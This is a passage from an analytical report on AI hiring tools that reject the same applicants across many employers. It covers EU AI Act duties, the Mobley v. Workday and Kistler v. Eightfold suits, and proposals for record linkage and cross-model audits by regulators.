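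The monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering systemic rejection. It requires a provider to analyse data on its system's performance in use, including, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. A vendor with hundreds of clients could take this as a reason to check whether those clients reject the same people. But the Act does not specifically require that check, and the vendor would not know how the same applicants had fared under its competitors' systems.

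Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models (foundation models). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". This definition seems to cover a case where one model leads hundreds of hiring products to reject the same people.

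The duties probably do not reach correlated rejection in practice. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, but any widely used model, even a weak one, can cause repeated rejections. Each developer assesses its own model, so none has to find out whether its model makes the same mistakes as a competitor's. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may identify other risks, but the code does not single out correlated rejection. Small classifiers like those of pymetrics are not general-purpose models, so these duties do not apply to them.

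### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test case on whether a vendor can be liable for screening applicants for many employers. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its customers control whom they reject. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

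Derek Mobley's discrimination suit against Workday survived a motion to dismiss in 2024, partly because he had been rejected more than 100 times. The court reasoned that Workday was the "common denominator" in those rejections, and that this, together with his allegations of biased training data, made a discriminatory effect plausible (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*).

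A run of rejections is much weaker proof. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. An applicant with a 1% chance each time would have a 37% chance of the same run. Nobody can say how surprising the run was without knowing the applicant's chances at employers that did not use the tools.

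The court has let the plaintiffs treat Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California employment law to proceed, reasoning that an agent can be directly liable for discrimination in the hiring work it does for employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, arguing that a vendor acts as an employment agency when it rejects or advances candidates before employers see them, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

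The agency theory does not cover criteria that an employer chose for itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in 2025 that Workday's software would be no different from a spreadsheet when it applied such criteria. If hundreds of employers independently set the same arbitrary rule, Workday would not be liable for the result.

To bring the age claim as a group, the plaintiffs had to identify a common practice, and the court provisionally accepted Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". But they object to the system's effect on protected groups, not to employers sharing it. They do not have to show that employers rejected the same individuals, and showing only that would not be enough.

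The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on each employer's existing workforce, which would suggest that employers have different models. Workday disputes this allegation. The complaint also links the Assessment Connector to pymetrics, which trained its classifiers in a similar way. Workday describes the Connector as only a bridge to other companies' tools.

Workday now argues that the applicants have too little in common to sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures the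 tools. It also says that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence whether or not an employer had enabled a disputed feature (112 had, and nearly 500 had not).

If those figures are right, most of these employers cannot have used the disputed tools to reject anyone. The figures do not show that the tools had no effect at the other 112 employers, because most applications fail with or without the tools. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

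Two parts of the 2025 order matter for systemic rejection even if the case later fails. First, the court held that applicants who want the court to stop the practice need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. This standard is closer to Creel's concern with chances than to Hedden and Raghavan's concern with who gets hired. Second, the court accepted that statistics on the system's net effect could support the claim even if some employers showed no disparity.

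Another suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether a vendor's scores count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law lets people see their reports and dispute errors, whether or not they belong to a protected group. They can also find out who obtained a report on them for employment purposes in the previous two years. If the law covers hiring scores, an applicant could learn that several employers had received the same score, which would otherwise be very hard to discover.

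### Linking one person's applications

Regulators could look for systemic rejection on a larger scale by linking each person's results across employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' datasets. Pymetrics gave every applicant a unique ID, so the researchers could follow people between employers without knowing their names.

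Other vendors may not be free to do the same. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each organisation owns its applicant data, which sits in a separate, password-protected account. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over the data for this reason. A regulator might therefore need the power to collect records from employers as well as vendors.

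A regulator could link records from several vendors by having each vendor convert applicants' email addresses into codes using the same secret key. The vendors would send the codes to a statistical office with the date, job type and outcome of each application. Matching codes would show that applications came from the same person without revealing a name. The office would miss links when people used two addresses, and an unusual series of applications might still identify someone. It would also have to keep the data from employers, because if they could look up an applicant's past rejections, one vendor's mistake could affect decisions even at employers that did not use its model.

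Counting systemic rejections would be easier than a bias audit in one respect, because it does not require data on race, age or disability, which is often missing. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the records they obtained did not include it. But the office would need an independent measure of qualifications to estimate how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Where privacy rules prevent linking records, Bommasani and colleagues suggest monitoring unemployment and the length of job searches through the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Unlike vendors' records, the survey can show whether people eventually find work, but it can't show whether a shared model kept them out of work. They also warn against relying on market shares, which are a poor guide to how much rejections overlap.

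### Testing many models on the same applicants

A regulator could also test products directly, without waiting for real people to apply to many employers. Bone and colleagues argue that auditing models in isolation is not enough and that individual firms would struggle even to identify correlated bias. They propose that central regulators run standardised audits to measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match.

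The researchers had each model make 121,600 choices between candidates, and they published all the prompts. A regulator could use this experiment as a template, running the same candidates through commercial products and comparing the results. It should also count the individual candidates whom every product rejects, because a comparison of group biases would not reveal them.

The regulator would have to test each product as employers use it, with their instructions and cut-off scores, because these can change who passes. It would also need new test cases regularly, or vendors could tune their products to the published ones. No single set of candidates would suit every product, since a tool that scores games cannot process a CV. A test on invented candidates would show only that products agree, so the regulator would still need real records to learn how many applicants are screened by several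 of them.

### Cost, confidentiality and legal exposure

Most of the expense of an audit would probably come from negotiating access, reproducing employers' settings, and linking and protecting real records. Computing power would not be a large expense. Bone and colleagues' final run took about 24 hours on a single chip, although commercial products might cost more to test. Small vendors would find audits harder to afford than large ones, so a costly audit requirement could make the market more concentrated.

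Vendors and employers also have secrets to protect. Pymetrics required the researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements covering proprietary company information, and the researchers' access to the data ended on 31 December 2025. Other researchers would need their own permission to check the results. A regulator could let approved researchers analyse such data on its computers and take away only the totals.

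A vendor that collects and shares data on race may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself or its clients. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, or from collecting demographic data at all. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

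A law could require vendors to share the data they hold, but they could still avoid collecting relevant data unless the law also required them to collect it. Legislators could reassure vendors by barring the use of audit results in court, but applicants might then lose their only evidence that a shared model had repeatedly rejected them.
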